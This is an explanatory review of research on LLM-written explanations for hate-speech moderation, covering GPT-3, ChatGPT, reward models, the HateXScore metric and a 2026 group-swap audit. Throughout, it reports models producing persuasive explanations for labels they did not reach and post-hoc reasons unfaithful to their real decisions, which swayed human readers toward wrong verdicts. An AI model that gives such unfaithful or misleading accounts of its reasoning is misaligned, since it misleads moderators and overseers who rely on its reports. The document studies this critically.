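In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues took 100 tweets from HateXplain that annotators had labelled hateful or normal. They picked 25 for each possible combination of the three annotators' votes, so the annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets. They told GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not. One prompt asked only for the explanation, another added "Let's think step-by-step", and a third asked for the tweet's context without suggesting a label.

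American crowdworkers saw a tweet with no explanation, with one explanation, or with explanations for both labels side by side. Each tweet had three readers in each of eight such set-ups, which accounts for all 2,400 participants if each person judged one tweet. Participants rated the tweet's hatefulness and the quality of any explanation from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings for persuasiveness and soundness, grouped by the tweet's label in the dataset.

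| Explanation | Non-hateful tweets: persuasive | Non-hateful tweets: sound | Hateful tweets: persuasive | Hateful tweets: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, for "hateful" | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.60 | 3.70 |
| Plain, for "not hateful" | 3.03 | 3.14 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Step by step, for "hateful" | 3.27 | 3.47 | 3.38 | 3.65 |
| Step by step, for "not hateful" | 3.21 | 3.41 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Context only | 2.71 | 3.09 | 1.86 | 2.16 |

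The researchers gave GPT-3 these labels, so its explanations could not report a decision it had made. Readers still rated the plain explanations of correct "hateful" labels 3.60 on average for persuasiveness. A classifier that got its label from a shortcut and then wrote an explanation would be in much the same position, and it could probably satisfy readers too.

For the non-hateful tweets, readers rated the plain explanations for the wrong label as more persuasive (3.37 against 3.03), sounder (3.49 against 3.14), more fluent and more informative than those for the right label. With step-by-step prompts, the ratings for the two labels were nearly equal. If a model can write a good explanation for either label, a good explanation for one is little evidence of which label the model would choose, let alone why.

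Readers rated plain explanations for "hateful" 3.60 on average for persuasiveness when the label was right and 3.37 when it was wrong. This suggests that finding a single explanation convincing gives a reader only slightly more reason to believe the label. Explanations for "not hateful" were more informative, averaging 3.03 when the label was right and 2.33 when it was wrong.

However, some of the labels counted as wrong may have been right. Readers who saw no explanation rated the tweets labelled non-hateful at 3.16 for hatefulness on average, slightly above the middle of the scale. For half of these tweets, one of the original annotators had voted "hateful". Some also contain slurs, which Wang and colleagues think made it hard for GPT-3 to defend them as non-hateful. Readers may have preferred the explanations for the "hateful" label partly because they agreed with it.

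A label can also affect an explanation without changing the model's verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) used five small open models as judges and compared their explanations with and without a label shown. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations differed by about 0.75 to 0.81 on the paper's distance measure, though rewording alone could account for much of that. The share of the wording that agreed with the label shown is more informative. It was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B but no more than about 0.10 for three of the other models, so some models are much more likely than others to produce explanations that support whatever label they are given.

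### How far the explanations moved readers

Wang and colleagues also measured whether the explanations changed how hateful the tweets seemed. The table gives the average ratings.

| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Plain, for "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Plain, for "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Plain, both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
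| Step by step, for "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

Readers' average ratings of non-hateful tweets differed by 0.91 points depending on whether a plain explanation argued for "hateful" or "not hateful". That is more than the 0.80-point difference between hateful and non-hateful tweets shown without explanations. When plain explanations argued for the wrong label, readers even rated non-hateful tweets as slightly more hateful than hateful ones, with averages of 3.64 and 3.57.

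Readers' ratings of how persuasive an explanation was poorly predicted how much it changed their hatefulness ratings. On non-hateful tweets, the two kinds of step-by-step explanation scored about the same for persuasiveness, but one raised the hatefulness rating by 0.09 and the other lowered it by 0.47. Readers found the context notes least persuasive, yet these lowered the rating by 0.34 (the paper gives 0.24, which doesn't match its averages).

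The paper's best-known finding is that the explanations led readers to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. "Misclassify" here means that the majority of three readers reached a different verdict from three other readers who had seen no explanation. It does not mean that they disagreed with the dataset's label. Because each set-up had its own readers, some verdicts would have changed anyway. If a share p of all readers would call a tweet hateful, the probability that most of a group of three will do so is

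$$q = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

and two separate groups will reach different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q). For a tweet that 80% of readers consider hateful, this is about 19%, with no explanations involved.

In one of the paper's examples, a single extra high score changed the verdict. The tweet says, roughly, that Twitter should ban the Nazis before worrying about its author. Three readers without an explanation rated the tweet's hatefulness 2, 2 and 4, so the majority considered it non-hateful. Three others saw GPT-3's claim that the tweet plays down Nazi ideology and rated it 4, 1 and 4, which made the verdict hateful, although they rated the explanation only 2.0 for persuasiveness. The 20% therefore includes an unknown amount of ordinary disagreement among readers. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence that the explanations influenced people.

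Showing both explanations together reduced the harm. The averages returned almost to their levels without any explanation, and the step-by-step pairs led to fewer misclassified tweets. The plain pairs still led to many misclassifications, though ordinary disagreement may explain a good part of these. Length was a problem for the step-by-step pairs, which averaged 173 words. Of the 300 people who received them, 69 did not scroll to the end, and excluding those 69 reduced the misclassifications further.

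Wang and colleagues recommend showing moderators an explanation for each side. This is sensible protection against one-sided persuasion, but there is little sign that it improved readers' judgments, which were about the same as they would have been with no explanation.

Studies of other tasks also suggest that explanations can affect people's judgments without making them more accurate. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to judge the political leaning of news articles before and after seeing GPT-4's answer. The answer made people more confident whether or not it matched the reference label. The odds of switching their decision were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanation style affected how often people followed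 a prediction but had no significant effect on their accuracy. People relied more on predictions with neutral or mildly persuasive explanations than on predictions alone, but extremely persuasive explanations did not seem to increase reliance.

The effect of an explanation also depends on its content. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that cited specific parts of the evidence and described how each part supported the verdict. People were no more likely to follow wrong advice with these explanations than with no explanation. Readers can check such an explanation against the evidence. They can check an explanation of a hateful post in a similar way when it cites the post's wording, but they often can't look up the statement the post implies.

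### ChatGPT on implicit hate

In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) had ChatGPT label tweets itself, whereas GPT-3 had been given the labels to justify. They asked ChatGPT whether each of 795 tweets from the Latent Hatred dataset was implicitly hateful and had it explain each answer in one sentence. They repeated the question three times in fresh chats and combined the answers. ChatGPT agreed with the dataset on 636 tweets, or 80%. Every tweet in the sample was labelled "implicitly hateful", so this figure is recall, as in the misogyny experiment.

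ChatGPT could still explain conflicting labels. One tweet asks whether identitarianism, a white nationalist movement, is a more viable option than the "alt right" label. In one chat, ChatGPT answered that it was unclear whether the tweet was hateful, because it names a group known for white supremacist views but contains nothing hateful itself. In another it answered yes, because the tweet promotes a white-centred future. In the third it answered no, because the tweet only asks for an opinion. Each explanation is reasonable by itself. But the tweet and the prompt were the same each time, so chance must have decided the answer, and a reader could not have learned that from any of the three explanations.

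Huang and colleagues then examined the 159 tweets that ChatGPT had labelled non-hateful or uncertain. Crowdworkers judged these tweets shown alone, with ChatGPT's explanation, or with the dataset's implied statement. A "hateful" verdict counted as +1, "not hateful" as −1 and "not sure" as 0.

| Shown with the tweet | Average verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.41 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 |
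| The human implied statement | +0.29 |

When crowdworkers saw no explanation, they mostly agreed with ChatGPT's labels where these differed from the dataset's. Some of ChatGPT's apparent errors may therefore be fair readings, or at least ones that ordinary readers share.

The paper reports that ChatGPT's explanations moved people significantly further in the same direction, with a t-statistic of −13.75. The difference was 0.11, which can't produce a statistic that large. Each tweet's score is the average of three verdicts, so scores vary in steps of a third, and with 159 tweets per group, even the least possible variation would keep the statistic's magnitude below about 7. With more realistic variation, the difference would be on the borderline of significance. The reported value would fit one of the comparisons with the human statements much better.

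The human statements had a much clearer effect. They moved the average from −0.41 to +0.29, a change of 0.70 that reversed the overall verdict. ChatGPT's explanations moved it to −0.52, about a sixth as far. Huang and colleagues consider the human statements less convincing because +0.29 is closer to zero than −0.52, but that comparison ignores the starting point.

These human statements also explained existing labels, because annotators wrote them for tweets already labelled implicitly hateful. For the identitarianism tweet, the statement is "non-white people are enemies". Someone who accepts that the tweet means this will call it hateful, but their agreement is weak evidence that they would have worked out that meaning on their own.

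People can also justify choices they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of AI-written texts. The researchers secretly swapped some of their choices before asking for a justification, and 39 of the 50 noticed none of their four swaps. Some gave reasons for the text they had rejected, while others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice. People's explanations may therefore not reflect how they decided, which is another reason not to treat a model explanation that matches a human one as proof of good reasoning.

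Huang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations of 100 tweets on a scale from 1 to 7. Informativeness did not differ significantly, but ChatGPT's explanations averaged 5.39 for clarity and the human ones 4.68. Much of this gap may come from the format, since ChatGPT wrote full sentences that refer to the post, while the human explanations often just name a group and make a short claim about it. A model that writes better sentences can score higher on clarity without labeling posts any differently.

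### What raters and reward models prefer

More recent studies have used better models, and one also used more experienced raters. For *Explain the Flag*, 18 people from organisations working on hate speech and online safety rated explanations in English, French and Greek. The explanations came from a system that combines a language model with a vocabulary of derogatory terms. The table gives the precision and average ratings out of 5 for the version built on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

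| Language | Content | Fluency | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.24 | 4.66 | 0.92 |
| French | 4.45 | 4.65 | 0.96 |
| Greek | 3.35 | 4.12 | 0.75 |

Content scores were lowest in Greek, where the system flagged more harmless texts than in any other language. The paper attributes much of the variation in content scores to wrong labels. Explanations of wrong labels were still reasonably fluent but scored lower on content. They tended to contain irrelevant details, and some exaggerated how toxic the text was. These raters penalised explanations of wrong labels, unlike the 2023 readers of GPT-3's explanations.

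But the people who scored the explanations had also labelled the texts. Someone who considers a text harmless will give a low score to an explanation of why it is hateful. The content score then mostly reflects whether the rater agrees with the label, which the rater could have judged without reading the explanation. The score can help find wrong labels, but not bad reasons given for correct labels.

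One part of this system searches each text for terms in the vocabulary and prompts the language model to classify whether a matching term is offensive in context. If only this part flags a text, the matching term was necessary for the flag, because without it the system would not have prompted the model. The system's design therefore gives some assurance about the process that no rating of the explanation could provide.

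Readers may also prefer an explanation because of information that someone other than the model supplied. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) had four open models write explanations for 30,899 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. For each post, a model wrote one explanation from the text alone, a second from the text and the human label, and a third that also drew on the target group and the stereotype that annotators had written down. Crowdworkers ranked the three explanations for 200 of the posts.

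The team then tested whether automatic raters shared these preferences. Two were reward models, which developers use to train language models and which score a text by how much people are likely to prefer it. The other four were the language models themselves. The table shows how often each rater preferred the explanation based on more information. The human figures are for offensive posts.

| Comparison | Crowdworkers | ArmoRM (reward model) | URM (reward model) | Language models as judges |
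|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label given, over text alone | 48% | 62% | 58% | 19% |
| Label and stereotype given, over text alone | 60% | 49% | 44% | 18% |
| Label and stereotype given, over label alone | 59% | 28% | 23% | 11% |

Crowdworkers moderately preferred the explanations the model generated when it was given the stereotype. The preference is noisy, since only 21% of the rankings for offensive posts followed the full expected order, compared with 17% expected by chance. Still, on average, people preferred the explanations that required the least inference from the model. A reader who sees only the text can't tell whether the model inferred the stereotype from the post or copied it from the annotator's notes.

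The general reward models usually gave lower scores to the explanations that named the stereotype. They gave higher scores to less offensive wording, and sanitising an explanation raised its reward by 37% on average. The language models' very low figures may partly reflect tied scores, which would count against them in every comparison. Vecchi and colleagues built their own reward model, HARM, which scored the explanation with the stereotype above the one with only the label 79% of the time. But they had trained it on that ranking, so the result shows that it learned the ranking, not how often it matches people's judgements.

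This bias could also make a vague explanation poor evidence of bad reasoning. Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward that favours inoffensive wording. The model might still work out that the post about hiring women implies they are less qualified, and label it for that reason, but write only that the post "may be seen as insensitive". Its explanation would get worse while its labelling stayed the same.

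Current models can also write convincing accounts of their own mistakes. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged which text a teenager had written, and later explained their judgments after learning the answer. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a variant in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model. It wrote, for example, that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. Yet it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. Naming a bias more often did not go with being less prone to it, though six models are too few to establish a general relationship, and DeepSeek's diagnosis may have been correct.

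### Explanations that justify a decision

An explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) acknowledges that models can write plausible reasons, which can help with communication, annotation and forming hypotheses. These reasons can also be useful in content moderation.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations make professional moderators faster. Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came without an explanation, a third with a general description of the rule they supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the relevant words. The tags might mark a group's name as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

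The general descriptions had no effect on speed. The tags saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds, which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Nine moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. The three who became slower had all worked with the tags first, before they were used to the material. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags.

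Calabrese and colleagues took these explanations from human annotations because the best available model for the task was too unreliable, with an F1 score of about 53%. The explanations therefore saved moderators time without reflecting any classifier's reasoning. They helped by directing moderators to the relevant parts of a post, so they had to be accurate about the post but not faithful to a model.

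Calabrese and colleagues also planted errors. A tenth of the posts did not break the rules but came with an explanation of why they did, and another tenth broke the rules but had a wrong explanation. The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly, even on these posts. That is reassuring after the results with GPT-3, but the two studies differ. The moderators knew their rules well and saw short tags instead of a written argument. Most of the explanations were also correct. If the model were wrong more often, it might mislead the moderators more, or they might learn to ignore it.

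Users whose posts a platform removes need explanations for a different purpose. Under Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a hosting service must give them a "clear and specific statement of reasons". In it, the service must name the legal or contractual ground for the decision, explain why the content violates it, and tell users how to seek redress. Where applicable, the service must also disclose whether it used automated means to detect the content or make the decision.

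Most of this concerns the post and the rule. If a platform removes the hiring post and explains that it demeans women by implying that they are less qualified, the user can dispute that reading or the rule itself. The duty to mention automated means concerns the process, but the provision does not explicitly require the platform to say which features of a post led a classifier to its label. A platform could apparently meet these requirements with an explanation that is true of the post but was written after the classifier had used a shortcut to flag it.

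Even so, users would be better off with such explanations than with none. In its complaint against Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte objects that users often can't find out why a post broke the rules, which leaves them little to argue against in an appeal. A specific reason would help them appeal, but it would do less to fix the cause of repeated mistakes. If a classifier flags posts because they name a certain group, each user may win an appeal by refuting the stated reason, while the classifier keeps flagging other users' posts.

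The same distinction matters for the language models that platforms are now adopting. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for moderation. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, listed better explanations to users as a possible benefit, and bias, hallucinations and trouble with sarcasm and coded language as risks. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invited public comments for industry-wide guidance. One question is how companies should make decisions transparent to users, including through appeals, and a separate question is how they should test and audit the systems. Clear explanations would help make decisions transparent, but auditors also have to change the posts and check whether the labels change.

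## HateXScore: an automatic score for the reasoning in an explanation

*HateXScore*, by Yujia Hu and Roy Ka-Wei Lee, introduces an automatic score of the same name that rates a free-text explanation from 0 to 1. The score examines the explanation and also tests its quoted words by changing the post. It doesn't use the human label, so a model can score well even when it disagrees with that label. HateXScore can catch some bad explanations, but a high score is weak evidence of good reasoning because a classifier that reacts only to a slur can score close to 1.

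### The four parts

HateXScore is the average of four parts:

- **Stated conclusion (S)** is 1 if the explanation contains a phrase such as "text is hateful" or "text is non-hateful", and 0 otherwise.
- **Quoted words (Q)** measures how much the model's probability of "hateful" changes when a program masks every part of the post that the explanation quotes. This is the masking test used on HateXplain, applied to quotations.
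- **Named group (G)** is 1 if the explanation names a protected group from a list, which by default follows the United Nations' list of targets of hate. For hateful labels, the program also checks the grammar to see whether the explanation connects the group to the hateful content.
- **Consistency (C)** is 1 if the label fits the values of Q and G.

With p for the original probability and p′ for the probability after masking,

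$$Q = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the explanation quotes nothing or the whole post} \\ |p - p'| & \text{if the label is hateful} \\ 1 - |p - p'| & \text{if the label is non-hateful} \end{cases}$$

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the label is hateful, } Q \geq 0.3 \text{ and } G = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if the label is non-hateful, } Q < 0.3 \text{ and } G = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{HateXScore} = \frac{S + Q + G + C}{4}$$

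Suppose a model labels the hiring post hateful and explains that "lower our standards" implies that women are less qualified. The model's probability for the hateful label falls from 0.92 to 0.35 when the program masks the quoted words, so Q is 0.57. The explanation states a conclusion and names women, and Q is above the threshold, so the other three parts are all 1. The average is (1 + 0.57 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.89.

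The fourth part adds no new information, since it follows from the label, Q and G, but it makes the score very sensitive to the threshold. In this example, raising Q from 0.29 to 0.30 would raise the score from 0.57 to 0.83. Hu and Lee tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the ranking of models stayed similar between 0.1 and 0.3.

### Results on six datasets

Hu and Lee tested seven models, all now old. The HateXplain and HateCheck datasets represent explicit hate, and Latent Hatred and HASOC, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, represent implicit hate. The ToxiCN dataset is in Chinese, and KOLD is in Korean. The table gives each model's average HateXScore.

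| Model | HateXplain | HateCheck | Latent Hatred | HASOC | ToxiCN | KOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama-8B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
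| Gemma-27B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

(The paper prints 0.733 for Gemma-27B on ToxiCN, but its four parts average 0.773.)

The score measures something other than accuracy. On HateCheck, Mistral-7B labelled 85% of the sentences correctly but scored only 0.55, mainly because its Q was 0.16. Gemma-27B was more accurate than Gemma-9B on five of the six datasets, yet its Q was lower on five of them. A low Q is ambiguous, because an explanation gets a Q of zero both when it quotes nothing and when it quotes words that have no effect on a hateful label. Some low scores also reflect formatting. In Korean, the program recognised a stated conclusion in only 47% of Llama-8B's explanations.

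The gap in scores between explicit and implicit hate is surprisingly small. GPT-4o's Q was 0.677 on both HateXplain (explicit) and Latent Hatred (implicit). This doesn't show that its quotations mattered equally in the two datasets, because each average combines hateful and non-hateful labels, for which Q measures opposite things. On average, the seven models named a protected group in 86% of explanations on HateXplain and 79% on Latent Hatred.

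### Agreement with three annotators

Three annotators with experience in moderating hate speech judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, in English and Chinese. They decided whether each one quoted relevant text that influenced the prediction, and whether it named the right group. Hu and Lee converted Q to yes or no at the 0.3 threshold and treated the program as a fourth rater. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

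| Judgment | Three annotators | Annotators and program |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted words | 0.758 | 0.783 |
| Named group | 0.731 | 0.746 |

The program therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. For the named group, this is good evidence that the program works, since anyone can check the group by reading. But the annotators couldn't see whether the quoted words had influenced GPT-4o's label. They could judge only whether the words looked relevant and whether the explanation connected them to the conclusion. Their agreement with the masking test suggests that when GPT-4o quotes words that look relevant, those words usually pass the test too. This pattern may not hold for models that quote less well, and the agreement can't validate Q as a measure of faithfulness.

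The annotators also decided whether each post was hateful. When GPT-4o's label differed from the dataset's, they sided with GPT-4o 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, but only 22.7% of the time if it scored 0.5 or less. This large difference suggests that the score could help find mislabelled posts. However, the annotators could see GPT-4o's explanation when they decided. A good explanation may have persuaded them, as GPT-3's explanations persuaded readers in the 2023 study by Wang, Hee and colleagues. Annotators who saw only the posts would provide a fairer test.

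### Doubtful labels

The clearest case is the mislabelled Latent Hatred post about hating white people. Gemma-9B called it hateful and its explanation got a perfect score, which drew attention to a real labelling error. But the explanation quotes the entire three-word post, so under the printed formula Q should be 0 and the total only 0.5.

Another perfect score is harder to defend. In a HateXplain post, the writer complains that people are already lying before noon, and refers to them with a form of the n-word that is common as in-group slang. The dataset labels the post "non-hateful", but the model labelled it hateful on the grounds that the word is a slur and the post portrays Black people as dishonest. Hu and Lee acknowledge that the word may be in-group slang here, but they still think the case casts doubt on the dataset's label. It may equally well be an ordinary false positive, a known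 problem with reclaimed slurs that *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines in language models. A high score can't distinguish the two possibilities, because the explanation would quote the slur and name the group in either case.

In a third case, a post demands that immigration be cut by at least 75% and adds that "Raise does not do enough!" The dataset label is "hateful", but the model called the post a political opinion, and its explanation scored 0.5. The model also found "raise" ambiguous. The word probably refers to the RAISE Act, a 2017 US bill to reduce legal immigration. That would support the model's reading of the post as political opinion, so the low score doesn't show that the label was right or that the model's argument was bad.

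### How a shortcut can score high

A classifier might label every post containing a certain slur as hateful. Masking the slur might lower its predicted probability of hate from 0.95 to 0.10. If its explanation quotes the slur and names the group, the explanation scores (1 + 0.85 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.96, even when the post quotes the slur to condemn it. A better classifier might detect several signs of hostility in the same post but mention only some of them in its explanation. If masking those lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.65, the explanation would score 0.56.

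One of the paper's examples comes close to this. The post reads "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam! The Klan is despicable." It seems to be an attack on the Ku Klux Klan, and the dataset labels it "non-hateful". An explanation that calls the post hateful because "white trash" is a slur against white people scores 1.0, although it also acknowledges that the post criticises an extremist organisation. Hu and Lee use the example to show that the score drops when an explanation is damaged. It fell to 0.5 when they changed the quotation to "white bubble", and also when they removed the mention of white people. Both edits changed the explanation but not the classifier's reasons for its label.

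The prompt also told the models to avoid "over-reliance on keywords". A model could follow that instruction by writing about context and tone while its label still depended on the slur.

No part of the score checks the implied statement, which is the more serious omission for implicit hate. In the hiring example, the model could quote "lower our standards" and explain that the post accuses women of demanding higher salaries. That explanation is wrong, but it would still score 0.89. The reward model built by Vecchi and colleagues has an advantage here because it favours explanations that name the stereotype.

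Quoted words don't need to contain the implied statement either. As with highlighted words, masking "lower our standards" can show that the phrase affected the label, but not whether the classifier inferred anything about women's qualifications from it.

### Scoring non-hateful labels

For a non-hateful label, Q is higher when the quoted words make less difference, presumably because a harmless post contains no hateful words to find. But a post can be harmless because of particular words, as in HateCheck's "No [group] deserves to die". Suppose a classifier gives this sentence a 0.05 probability of being hateful, which rises to 0.90 when "No" is masked. An explanation that correctly cites "No" and names the group gets a Q of 0.15 and a total of 0.54. If it cites "to" instead, and masking that word changes nothing, Q is 1 and the total is 0.75.

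That 0.75 is also the highest score the printed formula allows for a non-hateful label. Consistency requires a Q below 0.3 and no named group, so an explanation that earns the fourth point loses most of the second and all of the third. The single sentence "The text is non-hateful" scores 0.5, at least as much as a careful explanation that quotes harmless words and names no group.

The published results don't follow this formula. GPT-4o named a group in 99.7% of its explanations on KOLD, and its accuracy and F1 imply that it labelled only about a quarter of the posts hateful. By the formula, its average consistency should be no more than about 0.26, but the paper reports 0.98. The program probably used a different rule for non-hateful labels, perhaps one that ignores the named group and requires only that masking has little effect. An explanation could then get full marks by naming a group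 and quoting words that have little effect on the label.

This makes averages hard to interpret when a model rarely labels anything hateful. On HASOC, GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 imply a recall of about 20%, yet it had the highest HateXScore of the seven models, 0.83. With two worked examples in the prompt, its recall fell to about 3% and its score rose to 0.93. An average that improves when a model nearly stops flagging hate shouldn't be used to compare how well models reason about hate, even though HateXScore isn't meant to measure recall and some of the missed posts may be offensive rather than hateful. Separate averages for hateful and non-hateful labels would help.

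### Explanations that argue for another label

The consistency part doesn't check whether an explanation argues for the label it comes with. *SMARTER* contains explanations that don't. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to explain and label posts, wrote that one post uses "queer" to demean gay people and meets the definition of hate speech. It then concluded that "the post is labeled as 'Normal.'" It also described a sarcastic post about a border wall that should also keep out merpeople as ironic, but labelled it "Threatening". A fine-tuned T5 model made a different mistake. It argued that a post contained no hatred, concluded that the post did not qualify as "Not Hate", and labelled it "Not Hate" anyway.

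These cases resemble the "denial of misogyny" errors in the 2024 experiment. They are useful evidence because the explanation came before the label. In the "queer" example, the label can't have followed from the argument before it, so something else must have determined it, even if only a slip in the last word. HateXScore could still rate the explanation fairly well. If removing "queer" lowered the model's probability of "hateful" from 0.40 to 0.10, Q would be 0.70 and the total 0.68 under the printed formula.

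Outright contradictions were rare, as the earlier figures from *SMARTER* show, but additional training made them more common. Training each model on explanations written by the other raised the contradiction rate on HateXplain from 1.2% to 3.6% for Llama and from 0.8% to 1.5% for T5. T5's labels nevertheless improved, with macro F1 rising from 0.62 to 0.66.

Checking for contradictions takes little effort. The team used GPT-4o-mini for this check, and its judgments agreed closely with one author's on 150 samples (kappa = 0.92). Passing the check is weak evidence of good reasoning, since the same models could also produce arguments for wrong labels on request.

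### Whether a model stands by its reasons

Another approach is to ask the model about its reasons again. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that methods based on parts of the input are of limited use when toxicity isn't contained in particular words. They tested three Llama models and Ministral-8B on 1,024 unaltered texts from each of five datasets.

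A model first decided whether a text was toxic and listed reasons that, together, were supposed to be enough to justify its decision. In a new chat, the team showed the model the text and its list and asked whether any additional reason was required. One version of the question covered reasons found in the text, and another covered outside information. If the model had called the text toxic, the team also showed it each reason alone and asked the same kind of question. For non-toxic texts, the team removed one reason at a time, and the model was supposed to notice that something was missing.

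The table shows how often three of the models answered that no more reasons were needed for a toxic text's label. In the first two columns, the answer is about the whole list instead. The ranges cover the five datasets.

| Model | Whole list, text only | Whole list, outside information | One reason alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 89–98% | 90–95% | 8–30% |
| Llama-8B | 46–62% | 34–67% | 73–81% |
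| Ministral-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama-70B almost always confirmed its full list of reasons but seldom accepted a single reason. Llama-8B usually accepted a single reason but often added more anyway. Ministral-8B and the smallest model, Llama-3B, frequently repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

To capture such mixed answers, Mothilal and colleagues scored the sufficiency of each reason as

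$$\text{RS} = w \times K \times (1 - I)$$

Here w is 1 if the model's answer is that the reason is sufficient, 0.5 if the answer is unsure, and 0.1 if the answer is that the reason is insufficient. K is the model's confidence in that answer, based on the probabilities of the answer's words. I is higher when the model gives further reasons that are new and have high confidence. Llama-8B averaged between 0.34 and 0.38 across the datasets, and Llama-70B between 0.06 and 0.14.

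In one example, Llama-8B misjudged which of its reasons supported the label. A commenter wrote that the businessman Eddie Lampert should be "drawn and quartered" because the commenter's spouse was about to lose a pension. The model's first reason, the profanity and violent language, supports the label well, but when the model saw only that reason, it answered that more was needed (RS 0.04). It accepted its third reason alone (RS 0.80), although that reason was mostly that losing a pension can cause frustration and anxiety, which barely supports the label.

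Llama-70B's low scores are less clearly a failure. Mothilal and colleagues assume that each reason for calling a text toxic should be enough by itself, because one violation makes a text toxic. This works for separate offences, such as a threat and a slur, but not for reasons that are steps in one argument. "The post is about women" and "the post says that hiring them would lower standards" support the label together, but the first is no reason by itself to call anything hateful. A model that answers that more reasons are needed may therefore be correct. Llama-70B accepted single reasons as enough least often, 8% of the time, on the dataset of implicitly toxic texts, where several steps are most likely to be necessary.

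The test for non-toxic texts has a similar problem with biased answers. Ministral-8B did best, answering that another reason was required in 44% to 73% of cases. But it almost never answered that any list was complete, so it would have given the expected answer whether or not it detected what was missing.

Mothilal and colleagues distinguish this consistency from faithfulness and note that a model can be consistent while its internal process differs from its explanation. In their test, a model assesses reasons it has already written, which it can do without information about what led to the original label. A classifier that labelled the hiring post hateful because of the word "women" could still, in a fresh chat, identify the implied insult to women's qualifications as a sufficient reason.

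## The same sentence about different groups: a 2026 audit

If a model labels a post hateful because it attacks a protected group, the label should stay the same when only the group is swapped for another protected group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested this on four current models and collected an explanation with every label. The test used 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that exposed older classifiers' reliance on word cues. Each template has seven versions, about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, and the correct label is the same for all seven.

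The models were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all from Chinese companies. Each model had to give a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, in that order. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck as a whole. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences labelled correctly and the share of harmless sentences labelled correctly. Most researchers would accept any of the four as a hate-speech classifier based on these scores.

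### Excess error

Raw error rates for each group can mislead, because a test may contain harder sentences about some groups than about others. Wang and Song therefore compare each version of a template only with the other six. For a group g, let e_t be 1 if the model mislabels the version of template t about that group and 0 if it labels it correctly, and let o_t be the number of the other six versions that it mislabels. With N templates, the excess error for the group is

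$$\text{excess}(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(e_t - \frac{o_t}{6}\right)$$

A group's excess error is the error on its own version of a template minus the share of the other six versions that the model got wrong, averaged over all templates. Hateful templates give an excess false-negative rate, and harmless ones give an excess false-positive rate.

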